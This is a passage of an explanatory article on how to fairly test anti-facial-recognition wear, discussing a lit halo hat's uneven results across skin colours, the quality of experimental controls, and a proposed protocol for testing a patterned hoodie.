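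The team also reported results by skin colour, which revealed a problem that an average would have hidden. In the 2024 test, the lit halo hat prevented identification of 12 of the 22 white participants but only one of the 17 others. If skin colour made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tests. The team made many comparisons, which increases the chance of finding one such split, but its explanation that bright light affects pale and dark faces differently is plausible. The groups were small, though, and even a hat that hides 28% of brown people would fail with nine in a row one time in twenty.

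The controls varied in quality. Switching a lamp off is an excellent control because the wearer, hat and camera stay the same. Comparing a covered face with a bare one doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the fabric, which a covering without a pattern would have done.

### A fair test of a patterned hoodie

The same methods would work for clothing on sale. A test of a noRecognition hoodie could go as follows:

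1. Recruit at least 30 people of different heights, builds, ages and skin colours.
2. Choose the camera, the models and their thresholds in advance, and include at least one model that the designer did not use.
3. Have each person walk past the camera in their own clothes, a plain hoodie of the same cut, one with random shapes in the same colours, and the patterned one, in random order.
4. Count how many people the system missed for the whole walk, as well as how many frames it missed.
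5. Report every person's result, including the failures, and keep the video so that others can run newer models on it.

Suppose the system misses 2 of 30 people in the plain hoodie, 3 in the random one and 18 in the patterned one. This would show that the pattern itself has a clear effect, and a buyer would know that the patterned hoodie fails for 12 people in 30. Swearingen could arrange such a test without publishing his best patterns by lending printed garments to an outside team.
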